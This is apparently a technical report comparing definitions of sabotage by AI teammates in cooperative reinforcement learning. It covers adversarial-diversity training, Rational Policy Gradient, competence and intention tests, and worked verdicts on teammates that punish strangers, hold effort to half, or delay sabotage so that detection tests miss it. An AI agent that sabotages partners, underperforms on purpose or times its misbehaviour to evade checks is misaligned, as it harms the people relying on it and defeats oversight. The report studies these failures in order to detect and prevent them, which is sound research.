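Lauffer and colleagues define self-sabotage more broadly, as any behaviour that a training objective induces and that works against the agent's own interests in the underlying game. This definition includes D, even though D involves no handshake and also lowers the return with the agent's own partner.

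The two-part test can count D as a saboteur too, since D earns 0.9 with A and −1 with B. Unfortunately, the test also counts E, which earns 1 with B and 0 with A, the lowest payoff available against A. Yet E is the best choice when the partner chooses B, whereas D is not the best choice with any partner.

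## Is a saboteur a teammate whose policy suits no possible partner?

In that game, E suits at least one partner and D suits none. Lauffer and colleagues turn this difference into a test. They call a teammate's policy π rational if it is a best response to at least one partner policy σ′:

π ∈ BR(σ′) for some σ′.

By this definition, a teammate is a saboteur if, whoever its partner is, some other policy would have earned the pair more. One possible partner with whom no other policy would earn more is enough to rule out sabotage, even if the teammate never meets that partner or the partner's policy isn't sensible.

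The paper uses the test to constrain training. An agent can have any objective, including lowering its partner's reward, but may pursue it only with policies that pass the test. In principle, one can also apply the test to a teammate whose training is unknown because, unlike Lauffer and colleagues' broader definition of self-sabotage, it doesn't refer to the training objective.

Their first example is a game in which a victim chooses a row, an adversary chooses a column, and both receive the payoff shown.

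| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **B** | 0 | 1 | −1 |

An adversary whose only objective is to lower the victim's reward always plays E. The victim then earns −1 with either row, so it has nothing to learn. The constraint rules out E, because C or D always earns more. If the victim plays A, the adversary's most harmful remaining choice is D, which yields 0. The victim can improve on that by playing B more often.

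If the victim plays A with probability p, it earns p against C and 1 − p against D, and the adversary picks the action that gives the victim less. The victim does best at p = 0.5, which guarantees it 0.5 against any rational adversary. In a zero-sum game the constraint would change nothing, because an adversary that minimises the victim's return is already playing a best response to the victim.

Another of their games has no obviously destructive action:

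| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

E earns 1 whatever the partner does, but adversarial diversity still selects the pairs A with C and B with D. These look like two ordinary conventions, earning 0.9 in self-play and 0 in cross-play. At a cross-play weight of 0.25, they score 1.8 on the training objective, while two pairs that both use E score only 1.5. The paper doesn't report these scores, but they follow from its formula. Under the constraint, both pairs play E.

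### Training with a manipulator

Nobody can check every partner policy in a kitchen, so Lauffer and colleagues approximate the constraint with an algorithm called Rational Policy Gradient (RPG). RPG pairs each adversarial agent, called a base agent, with a practice partner called a manipulator. The base agent learns to maximize the reward it gets with its manipulator. The manipulator is trained on the adversarial objective, but can influence it only through what the base agent learns. If the objective calls for a base agent that drives on the left, the manipulator has to drive on the left too, so that the base agent gets more reward for doing so.

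Each update has five steps:

1. The algorithm makes temporary copies of the base agents.
2. Each copy practises with its manipulator and takes one or more learning steps towards a higher reward. This is the lookahead.
3. The updated copies play with the partners that appear in the adversarial objective, for example the victim whose reward the attack should lower.
4. The algorithm estimates how a small change in the manipulator would have changed what the copies learned, and how that would have changed the objective. It adjusts the manipulator accordingly.
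5. The real base agent takes one ordinary learning step towards a higher reward with its manipulator.

Write θ for the base agent's parameters, φ for the manipulator's, and O for the adversarial objective. With a single lookahead step, the copy and the manipulator change as follows:

θ′ = θ + α ∇θ V(θ, φ)

φ ← φ + β ∇φ O(θ′)

where α and β are step sizes. The copy's new parameters θ′ depend on φ, so the second gradient has to pass through the copy's learning step. Estimates of such gradients are noisy and need large batches of games. Training with RPG also took about three times as long as ordinary adversarial diversity. Longer lookahead did make learning more stable: in the first matrix game, it let the victim settle on the even mixture of A and B.

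The method also uses partner-play regularisation, because the base agent trains with its manipulator but is evaluated with other agents, which may lead it into situations the manipulator never created. A manipulator could exploit this by keeping the base agent from learning to handle those situations. The base agent therefore also plays some training games with the agents it will meet in evaluation, and learns from the normal reward in them. These games had a weight of 0.1 in Overcooked and 0.15 in the coin-collecting game. If the weight is too large, the manipulator loses its influence.

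Lauffer and colleagues discard the manipulators after training. They acknowledge having no formal guarantee that the base agents converge to rational policies. In an earlier version of their paper, they call RPG "only an approximate solution" and mention that bad settings sometimes made a manipulator's policy collapse until it earned very little reward. A base agent trained with such a partner might pass the test without having learned anything useful.

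### What the constrained agents did

The table shows results for the small kitchen with the dish dispenser. AD-RPG is adversarial diversity trained with RPG.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 220 | 2 |
| Adversarial diversity | 240 | 1.25 |
| AD-RPG | 240 | 240 |

The AD-RPG cooks did not block the dispenser, but they also did not find incompatible conventions, which adversarial diversity is meant to find. Lauffer and colleagues conclude that this kitchen has very little genuine diversity, and that agents score badly together there only if their training rewards sabotage.

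The second part of this conclusion seems too strong, because their own attack found a counterexample in the same kitchen. The counterclockwise cook, which they trained with RPG, reduced its partner's score to almost nothing without sabotaging anything. The AD-RPG cooks more likely scored 240 in cross-play because they had learned to adapt to each other. The attack was also unreliable. In the earlier version of Lauffer and colleagues' paper, it found a weakness in two of five runs, with scores of 4.6 and 15.1.

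The coin-collecting game leaves more room for different conventions. Agents pick up red and green coins and then meet. The game draws one coin from each agent's collection, and both agents earn 1 if the colours match. After about 10,000 episodes, the manipulators had led the two AD-RPG agents to prefer different colours, and their cross-play reward fell. It never reached zero, because the agents began by collecting opposite colours but then responded to the mismatch by picking up a matching coin for a partial reward. CoMeDi drove the cross-play reward to zero in the same game.

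To make sabotage easier to see, Lauffer and colleagues added a penalty square in one corner. Both agents lost 0.1 for every timestep either stood on it. CoMeDi's agents soon learned to incur large penalties in cross-play, whereas AD-RPG's agents avoided the square in both kinds of play. The penalties are better evidence of sabotage than the low scores in the kitchen, since no convention requires standing on that square.

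AD-RPG also produced agents that worked well with agents from other training runs. Lauffer and colleagues trained five populations with each method and averaged 1,000 games for each pairing. In a kitchen where one cook has to pass onions to the other, AD-RPG cooks who received the onions did almost perfectly with any partner. Two groups of self-play cooks, trained with different amounts of randomness, could not work with each other at all.

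Lauffer and colleagues tested the robustness of seven fixed victims in a version of the coin game where agents cannot see their partner's position. Alongside the unconstrained attack, they ran two attacks constrained by RPG. One minimised the victim's reward. The other maximised regret, the gap between the victim's reward and that of a helper that learned to do well with the adversary.

| How the victim was trained | Reward in training | Reward attack, unconstrained | Reward attack with RPG | Regret attack with RPG |
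|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Adversarial diversity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AD-RPG | 0.98 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| Against a reward minimiser | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Against a reward minimiser, with RPG | 0.65 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Against a regret maximiser | 0.13 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Against a regret maximiser, with RPG | 0.93 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

The two victims that scored zero throughout had learned nothing, because their adversaries sabotaged the training games. Among the others, the victim trained with RPG against a regret maximiser was the most robust. AD-RPG did little better than plain self-play under the regret attack, perhaps because its agents cannot adapt to a partner they cannot see.

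A high score against an RPG attack is weak evidence that a victim has no weakness. The self-play victim scored 0.96 under the constrained reward attack but only 0.16 under the regret attack. Both attacks work under the same constraint, so the adversary that the regret attack found was also available to the reward attack, which failed to find it.

### Best responses and dominance

In game theory, one policy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the partner does, so a strictly dominated policy cannot be a best response to any partner. Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved the converse for finite two-player games: if a policy is a best response to no partner, some other policy strictly dominates it. Zimper (2005), in *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies*, extends this result to games with certain infinite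 strategy sets.

According to Zimper, Pearce's proof uses an imaginary zero-sum game. In one version of the argument, one player picks an alternative to π and wins the alternative's reward minus π's. The other player picks the partner and tries to keep this difference small. If nothing strictly dominates π, then for every alternative there is a partner that keeps the difference at zero or below. By the minimax theorem, the order of choosing does not matter when both players can randomise, so there is a single partner that does this for every alternative. No alternative beats π with that partner, so π is a best response to it.

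The result holds only if the dominating strategy can be randomised. *A Primer on Strategic Games* (2011) points out that a strategy may never be a best response even though no other pure strategy dominates it. For example, suppose the first matrix game had another action, M, that earned 0.4 with either row. Neither C nor D dominates M, because C earns less than M against B and D earns less than M against A. But a coin flip between C and D earns 0.5 on average against either row, so it strictly dominates M.

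A teammate that always plays M is therefore a saboteur by this definition, even though every partner earns 0.4 with it. Calling this sabotage seems wrong, because playing M is just cautious and slightly inefficient. The definition also doesn't count a teammate that always plays C as a saboteur, even though a partner that plays B earns nothing with it.

Whether a policy is dominated also depends on whose payoffs we use, as *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) notes. The cook who dislikes onions may be playing a dominated policy if we count only soup, but a good one by the cook's own preferences.

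### When every policy is a best response to someone

A more serious problem is that the constraint, taken literally, excludes no teammate in the three-action game, not even one that always opens with S. The game's payoffs resemble those of the first matrix game, with S in place of E, but now the partner can play S too. Every teammate earns −1 with a partner that always plays S, so every policy is a best response to that partner. (This derivation and those that follow are not in Lauffer and colleagues' paper.)

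With the extra row, H and S yield the same reward against a partner that plays S, which is the tie problem. H therefore no longer strictly dominates S, but it still weakly dominates S because it never does worse and sometimes does better.

Requiring the partner to be rational as well does not rule out S. Pearce and, in the same year, Bernheim developed a stricter standard along these lines, called rationalizability. It removes every strategy that is never a best response, then removes those that were best responses only to strategies already removed, and so on. S survives every round because it is a best response to itself.

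Similar ties occur in kitchen tasks. If one cook can make soup only with onions that the other passes, standing still all game is a best response to a partner who also stands still. If a kitchen has only one serving tile and a partner occupies it from the start, every return is zero, so standing in front of the dish dispenser is also a best response.

Even if we excluded such hopeless partners, the definition would still miss the conditional teammate, which plays S after a partner fails to open with H. It earns the maximum of 5 with a partner that always plays H, so it is a best response to an excellent partner. Return from the start of the task depends only on the situations that the pair reaches, and this pair never reaches the one in which the teammate would play S.

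The cooks that blocked the dispenser may well pass for the same reason. They scored 240 with their training partners, as high as any method in the comparison. If no pair can earn more than 240 in that kitchen, these cooks are best responses to their own partners, and the definition does not exclude the behaviour that motivated it.

RPG probably prevented sabotage in part because ties give a manipulator few ways to encourage it. In the three-action game, S never earns more than H or T, whatever the manipulator does, so the manipulator cannot give the base agent an incentive to choose S. Partner-play may matter even more. It takes the base agent into situations that its manipulator never creates and rewards it for doing well there, so a threat against strangers now lowers its reward. The comparison with earlier methods does not show how much of the improvement comes from partner-play and how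 much from the manipulators.

### Partners that might do anything

Both faults involve a partner that never does certain things. A natural fix is to require that the teammate be a best response to a full-support partner, meaning one that takes every action with positive probability in every situation. *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019) credits Pearce with the result that a strategy is a best response to some full-support belief exactly when no other strategy weakly dominates it. A weakly dominated strategy can't be such a best response because the strategy that dominates it never does worse and sometimes does better, so it earns more on average when every case has positive probability. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* calls this "a one-line consequence".

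In the three-action game, this requirement rules out every teammate that plays S in a situation its own play can lead to. Playing S earns −1 from that point on. Playing H instead never earns less than −1, and a full-support partner always has some chance of matching it, so H earns more on average. The teammate that opens with S fails the requirement, and so does the conditional teammate, because a full-support partner sometimes opens with T and triggers the threat.

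Every teammate that never plays S passes the test, because it is a best response to at least one partner. One such partner plays H 45% of the time, T 45% and S 10%, whatever has happened so far. With this partner, H and T earn the same on average at every step, and neither changes how long the game lasts. Any mixture of them therefore earns about 1.43 on average over five steps, which is the maximum, so always-H and the coin-flipper are both best responses.

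By this standard, a teammate that alternates between H and T, starting with H, is not a saboteur but merely follows another convention, because it would earn 5 with a partner that alternates in the same way. Yet it never matches an ego agent that opens with T and then copies the teammate's last move, so it earns 0 with that agent, while a teammate that always plays H earns 4. Someone could have deliberately trained the alternating teammate to mismatch.

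The requirement also explains more of RPG's success. Neural-network policies usually give every action at least a tiny probability, and Lauffer and colleagues rewarded some randomness during training in the larger games. So their manipulators were probably full-support partners in practice, although the formal constraint does not require this.

But the same fact about neural networks makes the test unusable in its exact form. Consider an honest teammate that plays H 99% of the time and S 1% of the time by mistake. It earns about 4.80 with a partner that always plays H, close to the maximum of 5, but it fails the test because it sometimes plays S. Almost any trained network would fail for this reason, including a well-trained cook that very occasionally walks the wrong way.

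Accepting any teammate that comes within some small tolerance of a best response brings back the tie problem. A partner that plays S 99.8% of the time, and H and T 0.1% each, has full support. The best return anyone can earn with it is about −0.999, and a teammate that opens with S earns −1. A tolerance of 0.01 would therefore let every teammate through.

Preventing this would also require the partner to play each action reasonably often, say at least 10% of the time. With the most favourable partner that meets this condition, the conditional teammate falls about 0.013 short of the best return. The clumsy teammate can get within about 0.002 of it, so a tolerance of 0.01 now separates the two.

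However, this version also fails to rule out a more patient saboteur. Suppose a teammate plays H unless its partner opens with T three times in a row, after which it plays S. A permitted partner might open that way only once in a thousand games, and might then mostly play S itself, so the sabotage does little harm. With such a partner, the patient saboteur falls only about 0.0002 short of the best return, which is a smaller shortfall than the clumsy teammate has with any permitted partner. Every tolerance that accepts the clumsy teammate therefore also accepts this saboteur.

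## Does "deliberate" describe the behaviour, the training objective or an intention?

Wang and colleagues describe a robot chef in a kitchen with a corridor one tile wide. The chef cooks well, but if a partner comes too close, the chef makes a safety stop and stays where it is for the rest of the episode. This blocks the kitchen, so no partner can finish a dish. A partner that plays the best response to the chef keeps its distance and never triggers the stop.

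Two different training objectives could produce this chef. A designer who put safety first might get a robot that learned to stop as a side effect. Or the chef might have been trained to maximise a particular ego agent's regret, with a bonus for the return the chef earns with its best response. Stopping when that ego agent comes close increases the regret but does not change the bonus, because the best response never comes close.

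Wang and colleagues conclude that a definition based on behaviour misses this difference. The word "sabotage" suggests a deliberate act, and they locate the intent in the training objective. By their definition, an objective rewards sabotage if a teammate can score higher on it by becoming incompetent in states it reaches with the ego agent. A teammate is incompetent in a state if no partner could reach a set return with it from there.

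They read Lauffer and colleagues' definition of self-sabotage as working at the same level. This is only partly right, because the definition also requires behaviour that works against the agent's own incentives in the game. The definition doesn't distinguish the two chefs either. If the game rewards only soup, stopping works against those incentives whichever objective led to it.

Wang and colleagues' wording has a similar problem. The safety-trained chef also scores higher by stopping, and stopping makes it incompetent, so under a literal reading its objective rewards sabotage too. They presumably mean that the incompetence itself must raise the score, rather than be a side effect of something else that does, but their definition needs a way to distinguish the two.

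### What the objective leaves open

Even with that change, we cannot predict what a teammate will do from its training objective alone, because whether an objective rewards sabotage depends partly on the game. Adversarial diversity rewards sabotage in kitchen games but not on Rahman and colleagues' grid, where teammates that head for different corners gain nothing from it.

Training may also produce only some of the sabotage that an objective rewards. Without mixed play, Sarkar and colleagues' players stepped off the line in 16% of cross-play games, although doing so more often would presumably have scored higher.

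In the three-action game, Wang and colleagues trained teammates to maximise regret from the start of the game, then checked how likely the last teammate was to play S in each of the 341 states. The probability was close to 1 in over a third of the states. They also trained a teammate with their own method, ROTATE, which rewards regret and competence in the states visited during play, not just from the start. For that teammate, the probability was close to 0 in every state. The share of states in which the regret maximiser plays S doesn't measure how much of the possible sabotage it had learned. For example, a teammate that opens with H can ruin every game with an ego agent that opens with T by playing S only in the state right after those opening moves.

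The objective also has no effect on a policy's behaviour once training is over. If a second network were trained to imitate recordings of the regret-trained chef, its objective would reward matching the recordings, not failure itself. A partner who came too close would still get just as stuck.

A definition based on the training objective cannot classify teammates that have none, such as the hand-programmed ones that Wang and colleagues used in some of their tests of ROTATE. Their test set also included teammates trained with BRDiv, even though they consider adversarial diversity objectives a source of sabotage. They included these teammates on the condition that every member of the set be competent. This seems like the right decision, but it depends on the teammates' policies, not their training objective. Someone who meets the chef at work has to judge it the same way, having seen neither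 its objective nor its training.

### Would the chef still stop?

"Deliberate" could instead refer to the agent's intention. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) models an agent as having a utility for each outcome and probabilities for what its actions will cause. Roughly, the agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome.

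*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines this idea. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob intended to get the money, because he would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get it anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire even if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

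In symbols, an agent with utility U that takes action a intends outcome o if, for some alternative a′,

E[ U(a) ] ≤ E[ U(a′), with o held at the value that a gives it ].

An agent may act for several reasons, none sufficient alone, so the full definition allows the outcome o to be one of a set of outcomes held fixed together. The set must be as small as possible, to exclude irrelevant side effects.

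The two chefs come apart under this test. Suppose, with numbers invented for the example, that a partner comes close before the team has served any soup. The pair will score 80 if the chef carries on and 0 if it stops, while a partner that keeps clear would have scored 240. The safety-trained chef's utility is the score, minus 200 for the risk of a collision if it carries on. The regret-trained chef's utility is the shortfall from 240. (Its bonus is the same either way.)

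| | Stop | Carry on | Carry on, with the score held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety-trained chef** | 0 | −120 | −200 |
| **Regret-trained chef** | 240 | 160 | 240 |

Both chefs prefer to stop. If the score were going to be 0 anyway, the safety-trained chef would still stop, since carrying on would be worth −200. The low score is therefore a side effect. This chef intends to avoid a collision, because carrying on would be worth 80 if a collision were impossible. The regret-trained chef would have no reason to stop if the score were going to be 0 anyway, so it intends the low score.

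This result depends on ignoring side effects that the agent foresees. Ward and colleagues point out that the law also recognises indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends. A person who blows up a plane to collect the insurance on it indirectly intends to kill the passengers. By that standard, a safety-trained chef that knows stopping will end the cooking also intends to end the cooking, and the difference between the chefs disappears.

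The two papers disagree about partial sabotage. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent intends only the outcome it likes best among those it thinks its action could produce. If stopping usually leaves the team with one soup and sometimes with none, the regret-trained chef would count as intending the result only when there was no soup. Ward and colleagues criticise this, and under their definition both results are intended as long as the team would have scored higher had the chef carried on.

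An account based on intention can also cover sabotage that fails because the rest of the team completes the task anyway. In Ward and colleagues' account, intention depends on what the agent believes its action will do rather than on the result.

### Testing a trained network

Nobody can read utilities and beliefs directly off a neural network, so Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version of the test. An experimenter fixes an outcome in the environment and checks whether the agent changes its policy. Under this test, if the policy changes, the agent intended that outcome. Ward and colleagues prove that this version agrees with the original for an agent that adopts the best policy in every altered environment and, when another policy is as good as its original one, switches to that policy.

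The rule about ties matters for the regret-trained chef because, with the score held at 0, stopping and carrying on are equally good for it. Without the rule, it might stop and seem innocent. An experimenter could avoid this by subtracting one point for stopping. The regret-trained chef would then carry on, to get 240 instead of 239, while the safety-trained chef would still stop.

Ward and colleagues apply the test to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin while avoiding obstacles. Earlier researchers had trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far end. When they put the coin directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. At the least, getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in various places changed course to get the coin. Both agents were trained to collect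 coins, so this is good evidence that a policy need not pursue what its training objective rewards.

The test is harder to apply to the chefs because they have the same policy, so they act alike in every state the original kitchen can produce. Changing something they cannot perceive, such as the scoring rule, will not affect what they do. Only a visibly different kitchen could make them act differently, and even there a network trained in the old kitchen might keep stopping in the same place, whatever its training rewarded. Retraining both chefs in the altered kitchen would probably produce different policies, but this tests the objectives again.

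A change in behaviour can also be misleading. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user. One explanation Ward and colleagues offer is that the model did not recognise what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Similarly, a chef might resume cooking in an altered kitchen only because the kitchen no longer looks like the one where it learned to stop.

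### Why a shared reward leaves no selfish motive

People who ruin a joint project often gain by doing so. Game theorists call this defection. The entry *Defection* in the *Encyclopedia of Evolutionary Psychological Science* defines it as an action that can raise an individual's payoff but leads to a socially inefficient outcome. In a typical prisoner's dilemma, a player who betrays a cooperating partner raises their own payoff from 3 to 4 but lowers the pair's total from 6 to 4.

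To state this formally, write Pⱼ(s) for player j's payoff when everyone follows the strategies s, and give each player a weight αⱼ that is not negative. Player i defects by switching to a if

Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(s) and Σⱼ αⱼ Pⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ αⱼ Pⱼ(s),

where s₋ᵢ means that the others keep their strategies. The player gains and the group loses.

With a shared reward, no action can meet both conditions. Every player has the same payoff P, so the second condition becomes A·P(a, s₋ᵢ) < A·P(s), where A is the sum of the weights. If A is 0, the condition is 0 < 0, which is false. If A is positive, dividing by it gives P(a, s₋ᵢ) < P(s), which contradicts the first condition. The strategies can be whole policies and the payoffs returns, so the result holds in kitchen games as well as one-step games.

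A teammate therefore cannot sabotage a cooperative task to earn more of the shared reward. If it knowingly lowers the return, it must be pursuing something else, such as high regret, a low cross-play score or less effort. But having another goal does not by itself make a teammate a saboteur, because the safety-trained chef has one too.

The intention test is not sufficient either. A chef that cares only about soup intends whatever return it gets, because every action would be equally good for it if the return were held fixed. To count as a saboteur, an agent should have to intend a return lower than one it believes it could have obtained, which an agent that maximises the shared reward never does.

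Researchers who use adversarial diversity have no wish to ruin games, but that does not rule out an intention in the agent. Ward and colleagues count the necessary means to a goal as intended, so by their definition an agent that wanted low cross-play returns only as a necessary means of being different would still intend them.

### Which question needs which level

Someone choosing a training objective has no policy to inspect yet, so they must work out what the objective rewards. In the three-action game, a little arithmetic (not from Wang and colleagues' paper) is enough to predict the threat before training. With an ego agent that opens with T and then copies its partner, always-H produces a regret of 1 and the conditional teammate a regret of 6. Both earn 5 with their best responses, so no bonus for that return can change which one scores higher.

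Someone deciding whether to deploy the chef needs to know what its policy does when a partner comes close. The two chefs are equally useless once they stop, and knowing how they were trained would not help a partner finish a dish. The chef's training objective or intention might still help predict what it would do in untested situations.

Assigning blame also requires a view of what else the agent could have done. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare the action a with each alternative a′ and take the highest value of

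max(0, P(o | a) − P(o | a′)) · (N − C) / N,

where o is the bad outcome, C is the extra cost of a′, or 0 if a′ costs no more than a, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger N makes cost less of an excuse. Intention does not appear in the formula, so an agent can be to blame for something it did not intend.

In the invented example, the team certainly serves no soup if the chef stops and certainly serves some if it carries on. The regret-trained chef's degree of blame is 1, because it would have lost nothing by carrying on. The safety-trained chef would have lost 200, so its degree of blame is 0.2 if N is 250 but 0.9 if N is 2,000. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective.

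It probably makes more sense to blame the people who trained the chef, even if they only wanted a challenging practice partner. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without reading its warnings. They would judge him by the probability of harm he should have known, not the one he believed. Researchers have published accounts of self-sabotage since at least 2023, so a trainer who now maximises regret without safeguards can hardly claim to be surprised by the result. The extra training is a somewhat better excuse for omitting safeguards, since Lauffer and colleagues' method requires training a manipulator alongside every adversarial agent.

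## Which teammates does each definition count as saboteurs?

None of the papers discussed so far applies every definition to the same teammates. The returns and verdicts below are this report's own, derived from the payoff table of the three-action game with five steps and no discounting.

The six teammates are:

- Always-H, which plays H at every step.
- Always-S, which opens with S and so ends the game at once.
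- The grim trigger, which plays H until its partner fails to match it and then plays S. The conditional teammate from earlier sections checks only its partner's opening move, but this one punishes a mismatch at any step.
- The coin-flipper, which chooses H or T at random every time.
- The clumsy teammate, which plays H 80% of the time and S by accident 20% of the time. (The clumsy teammate in the section on best responses slipped only 1% of the time.)
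- The half-effort teammate, which has exactly the same policy as the coin-flipper, but whose trainer rewarded it for holding the team at half of its potential.

The table shows what each teammate earns with its best partner and with four ego agents. The later verdicts use the ego agent that always plays T.

| | Best partner | Always T | Opens with T, then copies | Random H or T | H, with one T at step 3 |
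|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-H** | 5 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| **Always-S** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Grim trigger** | 5 | −1 | −1 | 0.03 | 1 |
| **Coin-flipper** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| **Clumsy** | 2.02 | −0.67 | 1.22 | 0.67 | 1.50 |
| **Half-effort** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The clumsy teammate's best partner always plays H, so a step earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, and the game continues after each step with probability 0.8. The return is 0.6 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096), or about 2.02. With a partner that always plays T, a step earns −0.2 on average, and multiplying by the same sum gives a return of about −0.67.

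### The verdicts

Several definitions need a threshold. Return minimisation here means earning exactly −1 with the ego agent that always plays T. The strangers-only test requires the same −1 with that agent and at least 2.5 with the best partner. Competence from the start also requires 2.5, which is half of the best attainable return. Per-state competence applies a similar requirement to every state that the teammate reaches with the ego agent, as if the best possible partner took over there. With two steps left, nobody can earn more than 2, so the threshold in each state is half of the best return the remaining steps allow.

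"Yes" means that the definition counts the teammate as a saboteur.

| | Return minimisation | Strangers-only | Best response to some partner | Best response to a full-support partner | Competence from the start | Per-state competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-H** | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Always-S** | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Grim trigger** | yes | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
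| **Coin-flipper** | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| **Clumsy** | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| **Half-effort** | no | no | no | no | no | no |

Always-S does not count as a saboteur under the strangers-only test because it ruins the game with everybody, not just strangers. It does not count as one under the literal best-response test either, because the tie problem means that every policy in this game passes.

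The grim trigger, like the conditional teammate, passes the literal best-response test and competence from the start because it earns 5 with a partner that always plays H. Sarkar and colleagues note that agents can tell a stranger from a training partner as early as the second timestep, and this teammate does so. It fails per-state competence because, after a mismatch on the first step, four steps remain and no partner can earn more than −1.

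Wang and colleagues ran into the same blind spot when they trained teammates on this game. They prove that a teammate that maximises regret plus the λ-weighted return with its best response must reach

V(π, BR(π)) ≥ λ/(λ + 1) · R_max + 1/(λ + 1) · R_min,

where R_max is the highest return any teammate can earn with its best response, and R_min is the lowest that any can earn with the ego agent. Here those are 5 and −1. A weight of 1.4 therefore guarantees 2.5, and a weight of 5 guarantees 4. Yet at a weight of 5, their teammates still played S with an average probability of 0.21 across the game's 341 states.

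When they measured regret and competence in the states visited during play, the average fell to zero with a weight of 3 on the states reached with the ego agent. With no weight on those states and a weight of 5 on the self-play states, it was 0.08. These averages include many states that rarely or never come up, so they don't show how often a game ended in sabotage. They do suggest that competence from the start is the wrong requirement if you are worried about threats.

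The clumsy teammate fails the full-support test because it plays S at all, and fails both competence tests because it plays S too often. At an accident rate of 15%, it would earn about 2.60 with its best partner and pass from the start, but at 16% it would earn 2.47 and fail. It comes closer to being competent late in the game, when an accident has less to destroy. With three steps left, it can earn 1.46 and needs 1.5, but with two left, it can earn 1.08 and needs only 1.

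Nothing in the table separates the half-effort teammate from the coin-flipper. They have the same policy, so any behavioural test that takes only the policy as input must give both the same verdict. Raising the competence threshold above 2.5 rejects both.

Even the training objective may not separate the two. At a threshold of one half, the half-effort teammate gets its full reward while remaining competent, so its objective doesn't reward sabotage in Wang and colleagues' sense. An account based on intention does separate them, provided the half-effort teammate aims for a lower return than it believes it could get.

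### Moving the thresholds

Return minimisation counts more teammates as saboteurs if it allows some tolerance above −1. When the ego agent always plays T, a tolerance of 0.33 adds the clumsy teammate, and a tolerance of 1 adds always-H. The half-effort teammate comes last, at 3.5, after two honest teammates.

The strangers-only test gives similar results. If "high" means at least 2 and "low" means within 0.33 of the minimum, the clumsy teammate counts as a saboteur because it earns 2.02 with its best partner and −0.67 with a stranger. If the tolerance is 1 instead of 0.33, always-H counts here too.

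Lowering the competence threshold is more promising. With the threshold at 40% of the attainable return, the clumsy teammate passes in every state, because its lowest share is 40.3%, at the start. The grim trigger still fails, since −1 is below any positive threshold. Per-state competence then counts only always-S and the grim trigger as saboteurs. Any threshold from 0 to 40% gives this result, a comfortable range, although a higher accident rate would shrink it.

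The threshold applies to each state separately, which matters because an average over states can hide a threat. Wang and colleagues' guarantee for ROTATE is about average competence over the visited states. With a partner that always plays T, the grim trigger passes through two states, from which the best possible partner could earn 5 and −1. The average is 2, or 44% of the 4.5 for a fully cooperative teammate. If the five states from self-play get half of the total weight, that figure rises to 67%. The grim trigger would then pass a threshold of one half, even though it plays S as soon as it meets a stranger.

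A tolerance works worst with the full-support test, even when the partner must play each action at least 10% of the time. With the most favourable partner of this kind, the grim trigger falls short of the best return by 0.014, the clumsy teammate by 0.030 and always-S by 0.125. With a tolerance of 0.02, the test therefore accepts the grim trigger and rejects the clumsy teammate, the reverse of the intended result. No tolerance classifies both correctly, because the accidents lower the return more than the threat does.

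### Changing the ego agent

The literal best-response test, the full-support best-response test and competence from the start do not refer to a particular ego agent, so changing the ego agent does not change which teammates count as saboteurs. Under the other three definitions, the set of saboteurs can change completely.

If the ego agent always plays H, the grim trigger never encounters a mismatch and earns 5. Return minimisation now counts only always-S as a saboteur. Per-state competence doesn't count the grim trigger either, because it covers only states that occur in play with this ego agent. If the ego agent opens with S, return minimisation counts all six teammates as saboteurs, whereas the verdict under per-state competence depends on what they could have earned from the first state.

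Suppose the ego agent plays H except for one T. Always-H earns 4 no matter when this slip comes. The grim trigger earns −1, 0, 1 or 2 if the slip comes at the first, second, third or fourth step, and 4 if it comes at the fifth, because no step remains in which to play S. Cui and colleagues list graceful degradation with unfamiliar partners and not sabotaging as separate marks of a reasonable policy. Of these two policies, only always-H degrades gracefully in this sense.

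Only a slip at the first step reduces the return to the minimum, so strict return minimisation misses the grim trigger in the other four cases. A saboteur that waits for a few good rounds before punishing anyone would therefore not count as one under that definition. Per-state competence misses the grim trigger only when the slip comes at the last step.

Whether per-state competence identifies a saboteur still depends on the ego agent making the mistake that triggers the sabotage. The patient saboteur from the section on best responses plays S only after its partner has opened with T three times in a row. An ego agent that always plays T exposes it, but one that opens with T and then copies its teammate never triggers the sabotage, so the definition doesn't count the patient saboteur as a saboteur.

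### Kitchens and the dominated action

The second comparison uses four cases from earlier sections: the cook that blocks the dish dispenser, the counterclockwise partner, the chef that stops for good when someone comes too close, and the player who chooses D in Lauffer and colleagues' matrix game. These verdicts don't come from the papers either. The kitchen verdicts rest partly on judgement, because nobody has published the policies' returns from every state. The full-support verdicts also ignore small accidents.

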